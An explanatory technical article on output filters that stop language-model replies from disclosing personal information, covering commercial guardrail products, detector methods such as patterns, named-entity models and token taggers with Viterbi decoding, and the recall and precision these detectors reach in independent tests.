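# Output filters that stop language models disclosing personal information, and their limits

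## What output filters are and where they sit

An output filter is software that checks a language model's reply before the user sees it and can pass, block, mask or rewrite it. Chatbots, search assistants and customer-service tools run on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to answer the text they receive. Developers add output filters to these products to catch many kinds of unwanted text, from threats to copyrighted song lyrics. One common use is to stop replies from disclosing personal information, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Technical sources usually call this PII, short for personally identifiable information.

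Vendors sell such filters as "guardrails" and sometimes as "firewalls". In network security, a firewall is software that inspects traffic at the edge of a network. For a language model, it is a set of filters between the model and whoever it communicates with. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's filtering system, compares guardrails to firewalls because both intercept unwanted exchanges as they happen, whereas a vulnerability scanner mostly attacks a model in a one-off test. The comparison makes the filters sound somewhat more exact than they are. Many network rules check something definite, such as whether a connection comes from a listed address. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a personal-information filter that works by probabilities, and how it classifies a string of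 digits depends on the words around it.

### Where the personal information comes from

Personal information can enter a reply from four sources. The first is the training data, the text the model learned from. Models memorise parts of it, and *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that large models can reproduce such text when prompted. The second is the prompt, which is everything the model receives with a request, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and, in many systems, passages retrieved from a company's documents. AWS warns that if the company does not clean sensitive data out of those documents before loading them into the searchable store, replies can leak it to people not authorised to see it. The third is stored memory. Some assistants store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, so an illness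 that a user mentioned in March can appear in a letter the assistant drafts in June. The fourth is inference, since a model can work out facts that nobody wrote down. If a user complains about ward rounds, the night rota and the tram to a particular terminus, the model can make a reasonable guess at their occupation and part of town.

Text reaching an output filter carries no sign of its origin, so a phone number that the model memorised in training looks the same as one the user typed a minute ago. Model Armor, Google's filtering service, checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. It therefore cannot determine whether a number in a reply belongs to the person asking. Developers can cover all four sources with one filter, but that filter can't always distinguish a proper disclosure from an improper one,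 because the two can consist of the same characters.

An output filter removes nothing from the model, the documents or the memory store. Other safeguards do act there and are easy to confuse with filters. Removing data from a model means changing the model so that it no longer produces a given fact. A company can also redact documents before storing them, or restrict what each job role can retrieve. AWS describes both designs for assistants that search company records. In both, the model never receives the redacted or restricted information, so a filter has nothing to catch.

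From the outside, refusal training is harder to tell apart from an output filter. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, so the model itself writes the refusal. Jha (2025) replied on Microsoft's support forum to a developer who had switched off the content filters and still received refusals, which Jha attributed to the model. The difference matters in practice because a developer can reconfigure a filter in minutes but can't change trained behavior that quickly.

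An output filter mostly protects the people described in a reply from the person reading it. Filters on what users type usually protect someone else. Jathanna's SurrogateShield, for example, protects the user from the company that operates the model by replacing names and numbers in a question before it leaves the user's device. Commercial products often do both jobs with the same detector, the part of a filter that decides whether text contains protected information.

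### One reply on its way to the user

Suppose a heating company runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks who is coming to repair the boiler. The system looks up the booking, and the model writes, "Your engineer is Maria Lopez, and you can reach her on 555-0142."

The phone number is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself. Many people share the name Maria Lopez, but the name combined with the phone number or a home address singles out one of them. A quasi-identifier, such as age, town or occupation, is a detail that many people share but that can single someone out when combined with others. There are many heating engineers, but "the 61-year-old heating engineer in the village" may describe only one woman, whom her neighbours could name. Jathanna cites the best-known estimate of this effect, by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, that postal code,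 date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

OneShield would first send the reply about the boiler to a component that DeLuca and colleagues call the orchestrator, which passes the text to all the detectors at once. Some detectors classify a whole passage, for instance as hateful or as health advice, and others compare it with a store of protected documents. The detector for personal information uses rules, text patterns and small trained classifiers to extract spans, the exact stretches of text that count as identifiers. It returns each span with one of 13 types. For this reply, it should return "Maria Lopez" as a *name* and "555-0142" as a *phone number*.

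The orchestrator waits for the slowest detector and then passes all the findings to a policy manager. The policy manager determines how private the detected items are under the policy in force, chooses an action, and applies it to the text, which then goes to the customer. The detectors take no action and receive nothing from one another. DeLuca and colleagues separate detection from action so that a policy can combine findings and the company can change the policy without changing the detectors. For example, a policy may allow a person's name or mildly offensive language but block a sentence that contains both a name and any trace of hate. IBM supplies policy templates for laws that define personal information differently, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law. The heating company could similarly mask engineers' numbers on its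 public website but show them in the tool its dispatchers use.

OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so the total delay is that of the slowest one, the extractor for personal information. DeLuca and colleagues report that the extractor takes 0.521 milliseconds on average for texts of up to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), and that this time grows in proportion to length. They measured this on 1,200 user prompts, and model replies are often much longer. IBM has used the system internally since late 2023, typically for thousands of requests a day.

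*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), from a Polish research consortium, describes a family of Polish language models with a filtering layer called Guard. Guard works as a proxy, so every request to the model and every reply from it passes through Guard. It first replaces names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identity numbers with labels such as [PERSON], then runs its other filters on the resulting text. Kocoń and colleagues write that this order guarantees compliance with European data-protection and AI law in all later processing. That claim is too strong, because any name the detector misses reaches the later steps unchanged. Their published test of Guard used 1,600 requests, 1,000 of them disallowed, to measure how well the whole system separates acceptable from unacceptable content. It gives no separate figure for personal information, so it does not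 show how often the detector misses a name.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are real identifiers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 replies, ten of which contain one phone number each. It flags 27 replies, including nine of the ten with a phone number and 18 that contain only order references or dates. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 18 out of 990 harmless replies, or 1.8%. But its precision is only 9 out of 27, so two in three alarms are false. When real identifiers are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless majority can produce more false alarms than true ones.

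DeLuca and colleagues report a real example of this for a detector of text about self-harm, and the same arithmetic applies to phone numbers. They ran the detector on passages that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project. It found every real case, for a recall of 100%, and wrongly flagged only 0.24% of the harmless passages. Yet its precision was 37.5%, meaning that five in eight of the passages it flagged were harmless. Together, these figures imply that roughly one passage in 700 was a real case, so the perfect recall was measured on few examples unless the test set was very large.

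A false alarm does less harm when the filter masks a span than when it blocks the response, because the customer loses only an order reference instead of the whole answer.

### What each action does to the answer

Blocking is the bluntest action. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails discards all the content and returns a message the developer wrote in advance. Microsoft's Azure cloud behaves similarly for a reply sent in one piece. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the application normally receives only a field that names the content filter as the reason the reply ended, although part of a long reply can in rare cases come through. The customer with the broken boiler would lose the name, the number and any appointment time in the reply. AWS suggests blocking for applications such as general questions about public documents, where an answer seldom needs personal information.

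Masking replaces only the span, usually with a label for its type. Bedrock's masking would change the reply to "Your engineer is {NAME}, and you can reach her on {PHONE}." AWS suggests masking for summaries of customer-service calls, which makes sense because a manager reading a summary wants to know what went wrong and rarely needs to know who the customer was. For the customer at home, the masked reply is nearly useless. It is also not quite anonymous, because it still contains "her" and the engineer's occupation, which are both quasi-identifiers.

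A filter can instead insert an invented substitute of the same type, so that the sentence still reads naturally: "Your engineer is Ana Ruiz, and you can reach her on 555-0178." Jathanna compared the two methods on 1,123 user questions, using a score for how close two texts are in meaning. Questions with invented substitutes scored 94.85% similarity to the originals, and questions with labels scored 81.59%. When Jathanna instructed a language model to recover the hidden values in 100 questions, it recovered none of those replaced by substitutes and 1.53% of those replaced by labels.

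These results do not carry over easily to output filters. The similarity score almost automatically favours substitutes, because one name resembles another name more than it resembles a label in brackets. More importantly, SurrogateShield restores the real values before the user reads the answer, which works when the aim is to hide them from the company running the model. A filter that hides a phone number from the reader cannot restore it. If the filter substitutes a realistic false number, the customer would ring a stranger or an unused number, whereas a label would show that something is missing.

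In rewriting, a model composes the answer again without the offending part. When a complete reply breaks a rule, Guard sends the Polish model an internal "repair prompt" to revise or redact the passage, then checks the new version before delivering it. Operators can choose a fixed message instead. A good rewrite of the boiler reply might read "An engineer will come on Thursday, and our office can put you in touch." Of all the actions, rewriting can give the customer the most useful answer. It requires a second round of writing and checking, and Kocoń and colleagues include the second check because the new text is as unpredictable as anything else a model writes.

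All three large cloud vendors also let a filter report what it finds without changing the output. AWS calls this taking no action, Microsoft calls it annotating, and Google calls it inspecting only. Google recommends starting this way, so that developers can study the log and adjust the settings before they block anything. Until they turn on blocking, every identifier the filter records still reaches a user.

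### Streaming

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and most chat products stream the reply, showing the words as they are produced. Streaming spares users a wait of several seconds, but it makes filtering harder because a filter needs text to inspect and users want to see that text immediately.

One solution is to hold text in a buffer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that, by default, Bedrock's filter collects one or more chunks of the reply and scans them before releasing them. The user sees words arrive in bursts, with some delay. Azure's default works the same way. The size of the buffer affects accuracy as well as speed, since AWS advises developers to give its detector plenty of context and to avoid submitting single words or short phrases. A small buffer presumably gives the detector less context. If a chunk ends with seven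 digits, for example, the words that show whether they are a phone number or an order reference may be in the next chunk.

The alternative is to display text before checking it. In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, text goes straight to the user while the scan runs in the background. Once the scan finds a violation, the filter blocks the chunks that follow. AWS does not support masking in this mode because the filter cannot replace words with a label after they have been sent.

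Azure offers a similar option, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* says the warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The whole reply about the boiler is 64 characters long, so a customer could copy down the name and number well before any warning had to arrive. Microsoft leaves it to the application to delete text already on the screen. It recommends the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the faster mode for uses such as internal development tools. When Microsoft (2023) announced the feature, it restricted access to approved customers with suitable uses. The later documentation makes the feature available to all customers, provided that the person configuring it has permission to change filter policies.

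Guard falls between these modes. It holds back each sentence until it is complete, validates it and then releases it. The user sees only checked text, but if the fourth sentence contains a violation, the user has already seen the first three. Guard therefore stops the stream and sends a refusal instead of trying to repair the reply. As a result, the same reply might be rewritten when the system sends it whole but cut off and followed by a refusal when it streams.

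Many companies connect to filters through a gateway, software that relays traffic between their applications and the models of several providers. The gateway may determine whether replies are buffered. Bifrost, a gateway that can call Google's Model Armor, collects the entire reply before having it checked. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that when its gateway uses the same Google service, unsafe content may appear briefly before the stream stops. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that by default withholds the reply until it has passed a single scan, then delivers it all at once. This removes the benefit of streaming, and developers who find it too slow can switch to an audit mode that streams the text while the scan runs. Whether a phone number can briefly appear on the screen therefore depends on the gateway and its settings as well as the filter.

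### What the developer sets and what stays fixed

The three large cloud vendors leave most decisions about personal information to the developer, within limits that differ a good deal.

| | Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Azure content filter (Microsoft) | Model Armor (Google Cloud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on a reply | Block, mask, or report only | Report, or block the whole reply | Report or block; can de-identify text in the advanced configuration |
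| Built-in types | 31, including name, phone, age and several national numbers | Contact details, financial and government numbers, cloud keys, places | Basic: six kinds of number or credential. Advanced: those in the developer's template |
| Unit of choice | Each type, separately for prompts and replies | Each category, replies only | Each template; Google advises separate ones for prompts and replies |

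Model Armor's basic configuration checks for credit card numbers, US social security numbers, financial account numbers, US taxpayer numbers and two kinds of Google Cloud credential. It does not check for names or phone numbers, so the reply about the boiler would pass unchanged even with the filter on. To catch Maria Lopez's number, the developer has to write or adopt an advanced template.

The vendor also fixes the definition of each built-in type. Bedrock does not count a city mentioned on its own as an address, and its list has no type for occupation, so it does not flag "a heating engineer in Ludlow". Developers can add text patterns, but these work much better for booking references and serial numbers than for occupations, which can be described in endless ways. Azure lists cities and states among its categories, but it has no masking mode, so a travel assistant that blocked the city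 category would lose almost every answer. Quasi-identifiers are difficult for all such lists because the lists apply to items one at a time, and each item is harmless in most sentences.

Defaults matter as much as options because many developers will never change them. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* shows that, in the classic version of the company's developer portal, filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm run on every prompt and reply by default. Developers can adjust how strict these filters are, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. The filter for personal information is a preview feature and is off by default, so a company that keeps the default settings has no protection against a reply that contains a home address.

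Google keeps Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material permanently on. For the other filters, an organisation can set minimum requirements, called floor settings. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that Model Armor checks every new or modified template in a project against these minimums, so that a single team cannot quietly configure something weaker. Even with a strict template, Model Armor only returns a result, and Google Cloud states that the service or application that called it is responsible for stopping the text.

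Developers cannot change some of the filters' behaviour through settings. Bedrock masks the text of prompts and replies, but not tool calls or logs. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft lets the request complete without filtering. The model still has the booking in its prompt, so the customer receives the name and the number, and the only trace of the failure is an error message in the data that accompanies the reply. A developer who would rather send nothing in that case has to write code that checks for the message and withholds the text.

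## How detectors find identifiers in text

An output filter uses a detector to find identifiers before acting on them. The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns of characters. Others use machine learning to classify a word based on the words around it, and many products combine both methods.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the shape of a string. A pattern for email addresses might require some letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a full stop and an ending such as "com". Almost nothing else in ordinary writing has that shape, so the pattern is usually enough on its own. A pattern for payment cards might require 16 digits, but parcel and order numbers can have that many too, so detectors often add a checksum, an arithmetic test that valid card numbers are designed to pass.

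For payment cards, the checksum is the Luhn test. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number developers use for testing, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which contribute 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. Changing any one digit makes it fail. But one in ten random 16-digit strings also passes, so passing does not prove that a number belongs to a card.

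Redaction software from Pdf Tools runs these steps in a typical order. It searches for the pattern, checks the format and checksum, and then raises the match's confidence score if related words appear nearby. The developer chooses whether the software rejects a match that fails the checksum or only lowers its score.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco that ignores checksums and relies on context. The detector's rules count the last four digits of a card as a card number if the text presents them that way, although four digits could never pass the full test for a card number. The rules exclude 4111 1111 1111 1111 when the text calls it an order number, although it passes that test. Hsu and Berlin leave checksums to later software because the rules for valid numbers differ between countries and change over time.

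Patterns work poorly for names, which have no fixed format. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran a set of patterns alone on intensive-care nursing notes in which realistic substitutes had replaced the real identifiers. The patterns found only 25.7% of the identifiers, though 87.1% of what they flagged was correct.

### Named-entity recognition and Presidio

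Named-entity recognition is the task of marking the names of people, organisations and places in text. Annotators mark the names in a large collection of sentences, and a model trained on those sentences learns which words and contexts tend to indicate a name. Such a model can mark "Maria Lopez" in "Your engineer is Maria Lopez" even if her name never appeared in its training text. It can also miss an unusual name, or mark "rose" in "a rose by the door" as a person's name.

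Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines this method with patterns. According to Presidio's *Text anonymization*, its two main parts are an analyzer that finds identifiers and an anonymizer that then removes, replaces, hashes or encrypts them. The analyzer holds many recognizers, each for particular types of identifier. Some use patterns and checksums, some use lists of words to flag, and others use a named-entity model. Developers can swap in a different model or run several at once.

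Each recognizer returns a span, a type and a confidence score. Presidio then looks for context words near the span and raises the score if it finds them. In an invented example, a phone recognizer gives "555-0142" a score of 0.4, and the word "phone" nearby adds 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, Presidio would report the number in "her phone is 555-0142" but not in a reply containing only the number. According to Microsoft's documentation, the default threshold is 0, so Presidio returns even the weakest match unless the developer raises the threshold.

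Weak matches are common for some types of identifier. A driving licence number could be any nine digits, and Presidio's developers warn that the toolkit may flag other numbers by mistake. They suggest raising the threshold or removing recognizers that the application does not need. Missed identifiers are the more serious problem in outside tests such as *REDACT* (2026), where Presidio found few of the most sensitive details.

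In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) similarly use rules for phone, card and tax numbers, and a trained model for names and addresses. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. On addresses in Russian text, one version of their model scored an F1 of zero by itself, because it marked the street, city and flat number as separate spans and the test accepted only the whole address. The score rose to 68.7% once software joined the pieces. A filter that masked all the pieces separately would also have hidden the address.

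### Models that take the labels as input

A conventional named-entity model can mark only the types it learned in training. *GLiNER* (2023) introduced a model that takes the list of types as input along with the text. A developer might give it the boiler reply and the labels "person", "phone number" and "occupation".

The model first converts each label and each candidate span of text, such as "Maria", "Maria Lopez" or "engineer", into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then multiplies each span's vector by each label's vector, entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. This value serves as the probability that the label applies to the span, and the model returns the spans above a threshold.

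Adding a type of identifier therefore requires only a new label. This helps with quasi-identifiers such as occupation, for which Amazon's filter has no built-in type. However, the detector may not find the new type accurately.

In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) adapted a later version of GLiNER to detect personal information. They trained it on 4,910 synthetic texts in seven languages, which a large language model had written and labelled with 42 types of identifier. Spans can overlap, so the model can mark both the full name "Maria Lopez" and the surname "Lopez". A filter could then mask only the surname, which might suit a company whose engineers go by first names.

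In the usual design, the model processes the labels again with every text, and Hsu and Berlin point out that longer descriptions make this slower. Minko and colleagues also built a version that processes the labels separately and stores the result. It handled 54 requests a second, against 51 for the version that processes labels and text together, but it was worse at finding names before any clean-up, with an F1 of 63.7% against 74.6%.

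### A tag for every token

GLiNER scores whole stretches of text, whereas a token classifier tags each token and assembles spans from the tags. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a token classifier that is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop.

Privacy Filter covers eight categories. Six concern private individuals: names (including usernames), addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates. The other two are account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model is meant to ignore public figures and company switchboards, but that distinction is hard to apply. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody. Dates also caused 44.5% of the false alarms in a small test of 100 template-based examples in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation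 in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI built the detector. The developers started with a small language model trained to predict the next token, as chatbots are. They replaced the layer that chooses the next token with one that chooses a tag, and let the model use the words after a token as well as those before it. Then they trained it on labelled examples, some from public data and some synthetic. A larger OpenAI model supplied labels where the public data lacked them.

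The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 50 million of them for each token. It can tag a text of up to 128,000 tokens in one pass. When processing a token, each of its eight layers can use a window of 257 tokens, made up of the token itself, the 128 before it and the 128 after it.

The tags record where each span starts and stops. A token can begin a span, continue it, end it, or form a span by itself. With eight categories, these four positions give 32 tags. A 33rd tag, "outside", marks tokens that belong to no identifier. The model gives each token a score for every tag.

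### Choosing a legal sequence of tags

Picking the highest-scoring tag for each token can produce tags that do not fit together. The example below uses invented scores for the text "Maria Lopez called". It treats each word as one token and considers only the tags for names.

| | Outside | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Lopez | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
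| called | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The highest-scoring tags are "single" for "Maria", "end" for "Lopez" and "outside" for "called". This sequence is invalid because an "end" tag has to follow a "begin" or "inside" tag of the same category. Software that received it might mask "Maria" as a complete name and discard the "end" tag, leaving "Lopez" in the reply.

Privacy Filter avoids this with Viterbi decoding, which finds the legal tag sequence with the highest total score. It works through the text from left to right, and at each step it keeps only the best legal sequence ending in each possible tag.

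At "Maria", a sequence can start with "outside" (1.0), "begin" (2.6) or "single" (2.9). At "Lopez", the tag "end" can follow only "begin", for a total of 2.6 + 3.0 = 5.6. The best sequence ending in "single" uses "single" twice and totals 2.9 + 1.5 = 4.4, and the best one ending in "outside" totals 2.9 + 1.2 = 4.1. At "called", the decoder adds "outside" to the highest-scoring sequence, for a total of 5.6 + 4.0 = 9.6. No other legal sequence scores more than 8.4. The decoder then returns the tags "begin", "end" and "outside", and the filter masks the full name.

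The decoder chose a tag for "Maria" that scored 0.3 points below the highest-scoring one so that the sequence as a whole would make sense. It also avoids checking every possible sequence. With 33 tags, a text of 16 tokens has more than a trillion trillion possible sequences, but the decoder compares at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of neighbouring tags at each step.

Viterbi decoding cannot repair every boundary, because a span can start or stop only where a token does. A token may, for example, contain both the last digit of an identifier and the full stop after it. In an early check of a different tagger, Graehl (*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, 2026) found that only 92% of the correct spans had both edges on token boundaries. Graehl added a small model that can move each edge by one character.

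### Trading recall against precision

Developers can adjust the decoder without retraining the model. Each of its six settings adds a number to a sequence's score whenever the sequence takes a particular kind of step. A positive number makes that step more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. Software Mansion's *ViterbiBiases*, which covers a version of the model for app developers, lists the steps as staying outside a span, starting a span, continuing it, ending it, returning outside after it, and starting another span immediately after it.

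Suppose a phone number scores 2.0 for "outside" and 1.7 for "single", and an order reference elsewhere scores 2.0 and 1.6. With all settings at zero, the filter masks neither. If the developer adds 0.5 to the score for starting a span, the "single" scores rise to 2.2 and 2.1, and the filter masks both. Recall rises because the filter catches the phone number, but precision may fall because it also masks the order reference. Adding to the score for staying outside has the opposite effect. The settings for continuing and ending a span change how much text the filter masks once it has started.

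The sign is easy to get wrong. In its comment on starting a span, Software Mansion recommends a negative number for higher recall, which contradicts the general rule on the same page. A developer who followed that advice would miss more identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues advise testing the settings on the kind of text the filter will handle, and list reliance on untested defaults as a misuse.

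Privacy Filter has no setting for adding a category, so a company that wants it to mark occupations has to train it further. A GLiNER user would add a label instead.

### OpenAI's benchmark results

Privacy Filter's best-known score, a token-level F1 of 0.960, comes from PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six European languages with labelled identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues matched the collection's many labels to their own eight categories, counting passport, tax and bank numbers as account numbers, and left out labels with no match. They tested the model on the collection's test set and did not train it on the collection.

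They also tested the model on SPY, a collection of legal questions and medical consultations. Zaratiana and colleagues describe SPY as naturally occurring text, but its name stands for "Synthetic PII Yesterday", and de Bourcy and colleagues call it synthetic. The SPY tests measured the effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task.

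| Test, counted by tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, before the label review | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k, after the label review | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| SPY, no fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, fine-tuned on 1% of the training data | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| SPY, fine-tuned on 10% of the training data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

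The model's low starting score on SPY partly reflects the dataset's conventions. SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so masking the name of a doctor mentioned in a patient's question counts as a false alarm, even though the filter correctly found a name. The dataset also contains unusual account numbers, which lowered recall. With a little training, the model learned to handle both. This is encouraging for a company that has a clear policy and some labelled text of its own, but the final score measures performance only on more text from the same synthetic collection.

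Scores also depend on whether they are counted by tokens or by exact spans. A filter that masks all but the last token of an address gets most of the credit by tokens and none by exact spans. On PII-Masking-300k, the exact-span score was 0.926 before the label review and 0.942 after it. The gap between token and span scores was much wider on CredData, a collection of code containing passwords and keys, where F1 was 0.842 by tokens and 0.617 by spans. Other researchers who tested the untrained model on SPY required exact spans and got lower scores than OpenAI. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 0.464 on the medical part and 0.453 on the legal part. Zaratiana and colleagues, using 100 documents from each part, measured 0.386 and 0.360.

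### Clues, languages and distance

De Bourcy and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on a clue to the type of identifier. They generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. In the first, the clue came just before the identifier, as in "This is my home landline number", followed by the number. In the second, the clue came just after the identifier, and in the third, the identifier appeared alone.

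| Recall | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Name | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| Account number | 0.797 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.894 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| All categories | 0.584 | 0.705 | 0.863 |

Detectors can recognize email addresses by their format, with little need for a clue, but they rely heavily on one to find phone numbers and dates. A filter that checks only the model's reply often lacks that clue because it is in the user's question, as when a customer asks for an engineer's phone number and the model replies with only the digits. In this test, the detector missed about two-thirds of phone numbers that appeared without a clue. It did poorly on home addresses in every condition, even though the clue was unambiguous.

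On PII-Masking-300k, recall varied by language from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French. De Bourcy and colleagues generated new texts in roughly the same format for 13 more languages. F1 on these texts ranged from 0.758 for Hausa to 0.933 for Portuguese, with all the others between 0.85 and 0.92.

Short examples with the clue first were harder. Recall was 0.956 for English but only 0.715 to 0.821 for the 11 other languages compared. The English figure covers 1,181 examples with the clue first, the same number as in the test of clues, where recall was 0.863. De Bourcy and colleagues do not explain why the two English figures differ, so the size of the gap between English and other languages is uncertain.

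Uppala found far lower scores on MultiCoNER, a multilingual collection for general named-entity recognition. F1 for people's names averaged 0.212 over seven languages in the Latin alphabet, and was 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian. Uppala attributes this mainly to the text being unlike the model's training data. Another likely cause is that general collections name many public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. That would lower the scores in every language, but it does not obviously explain why Hindi, at 0.268, scored so much higher than Ukrainian.

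In another of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later, labelled only "marigold". The detector's recall fell as the gap between the two statements grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such cases. The narrow window may also contribute. If all eight layers have the same window, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens towards a given word, so a definition further back than that cannot affect that word's tag.

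In tests with unusual formatting, recall ranged from 0.631 to 0.976 depending on the format, and precision fell as low as 0.273.

### Why the headline score says little about real replies

De Bourcy and colleagues found that many of the model's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the dataset, so they corrected its labels in two stages. The first stage used fixed rules to resolve conflicting labels and remove labels from placeholders such as "Unknown". The 0.960 figure from "before" the review already includes these corrections.

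In the second stage, a language model reviewed the spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. It classified about 10,000 of them as real identifiers, and the team stopped counting these as false alarms. People checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with all of them, so most of the corrections are probably right. The team tried the same review on labelled identifiers that Privacy Filter had missed, but made no corrections there because the model's decisions matched people's only 85% of the time. The second stage could therefore reduce the count of false alarms but not the count of misses, and precision rose by 2.8 percentage points while recall hardly changed.

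The corrections changed F1 by little more than a percentage point, so they are the smaller limitation. Uppala tested the model on 2,000 examples from the same collection and describes no label corrections. Using exact span matching, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.855, compared with OpenAI's 0.926. Differences in how the two teams matched the categories may account for some of that gap.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an identifier, and the labels in synthetic datasets are often odd. Hsu and Berlin examined a related collection from the same publisher, AI4Privacy. One sentence in it reminds somebody to bring "your YV9022888", and the code is labelled as a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the collection under written definitions that require such evidence. For passports, driving licences, payment cards,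 social security numbers and tax numbers, between 59% and 86% of the examples labelled positive in either set were positive only in the original. Switching between the two sets changed some detectors' recall by as much as 69 percentage points, even though the detectors flagged the same text. Privacy Filter's broad account category would hide some of these disagreements, since the filter does not have to distinguish passport numbers from tax numbers.

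Synthetic collections also contain far more identifiers than ordinary conversation does, so a detector that reaches 94% precision on them cannot be expected to match that in a chatbot. Hsu and Berlin tried to correct for this by setting each detector's threshold on 100,000 real conversations, allowing false alarms in at most 0.1% of them for each category of identifier. At that setting, Privacy Filter still found 99.0% of the email addresses and 94.8% of the phone numbers in their relabelled AI4Privacy data.

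Privacy Filter did much worse on hospital text. Burkin ran it at its default settings and counted an identifier as found if the filter marked any part of it. Recall was 32.9% on nursing notes, 28.8% on hospital discharge summaries and 70.2% on synthetic medical search queries. Burkin used the US health-privacy definition of an identifier, which covers details that Privacy Filter may ignore by design, such as admission dates. The hospital texts also contained substitute names and places. Even allowing for these factors, recall was far below the 98% on PII-Masking-300k.

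A detector's average recall can hide large differences between types of identifier. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 97.4% of patients' names and 84.7% of caregivers' names in hospital notes, but only 12.6% of healthcare organisations and no professions. Privacy Filter has no category for organisations or professions, so it can replace a patient's name with a label and still leave the clinic and the patient's job in a reply.

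## Missed identifiers and false alarms in independent tests

Outside researchers have tested detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages, scanned paperwork, tutoring chats and the output of fine-tuned models. Presidio, an open-source toolkit, found 97% of the target items in one of these tests and 7% in another. The difference comes mostly from what the researchers set it to find and how they defined success.

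### Presidio at 7% and at 97%

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow built *REDACT*, a collection of 13,427 synthetic records written by a language model, including emails, support tickets and chat transcripts. The records contain 51 types of information in three tiers of sensitivity. The top tier covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, crime, health, allergies and date of birth. The middle tier includes names, phone numbers and passport numbers, and the lowest includes quasi-identifiers such as city and job title.

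The team ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. They counted an item as found if the detector marked any part of it and gave it the right type. Two of the detectors, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, are general-purpose language models that the team instructed to list the personal information in each text.

| | Recall, top tier | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span |
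|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER | 0.42 | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.57 | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

Presidio's patterns suit phone numbers better than diagnoses or criminal convictions, which can be worded in almost any way. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude found 84%. Presidio came last in every language, so the range of languages in the test does not fully explain its low score.

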